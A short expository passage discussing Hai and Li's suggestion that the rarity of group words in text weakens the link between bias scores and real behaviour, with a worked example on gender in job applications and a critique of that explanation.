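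Hai and Li suggest that the rarity of group words in ordinary text may help explain why bias scores correlate poorly with behaviour in use. This rarity could make a bias look smaller. If 30% of job applications reveal the applicant's gender, and a system rates women 10 points lower than men in those applications, the average gap over all applications is only 3 points. But the gap would shrink in the same proportion for every system that reads those applications, so rarity cannot by itself explain why a score fails to rank systems correctly. Hai and Li did not measure any system's decisions, and they leave the link between linear probes and harm in use as an open question.
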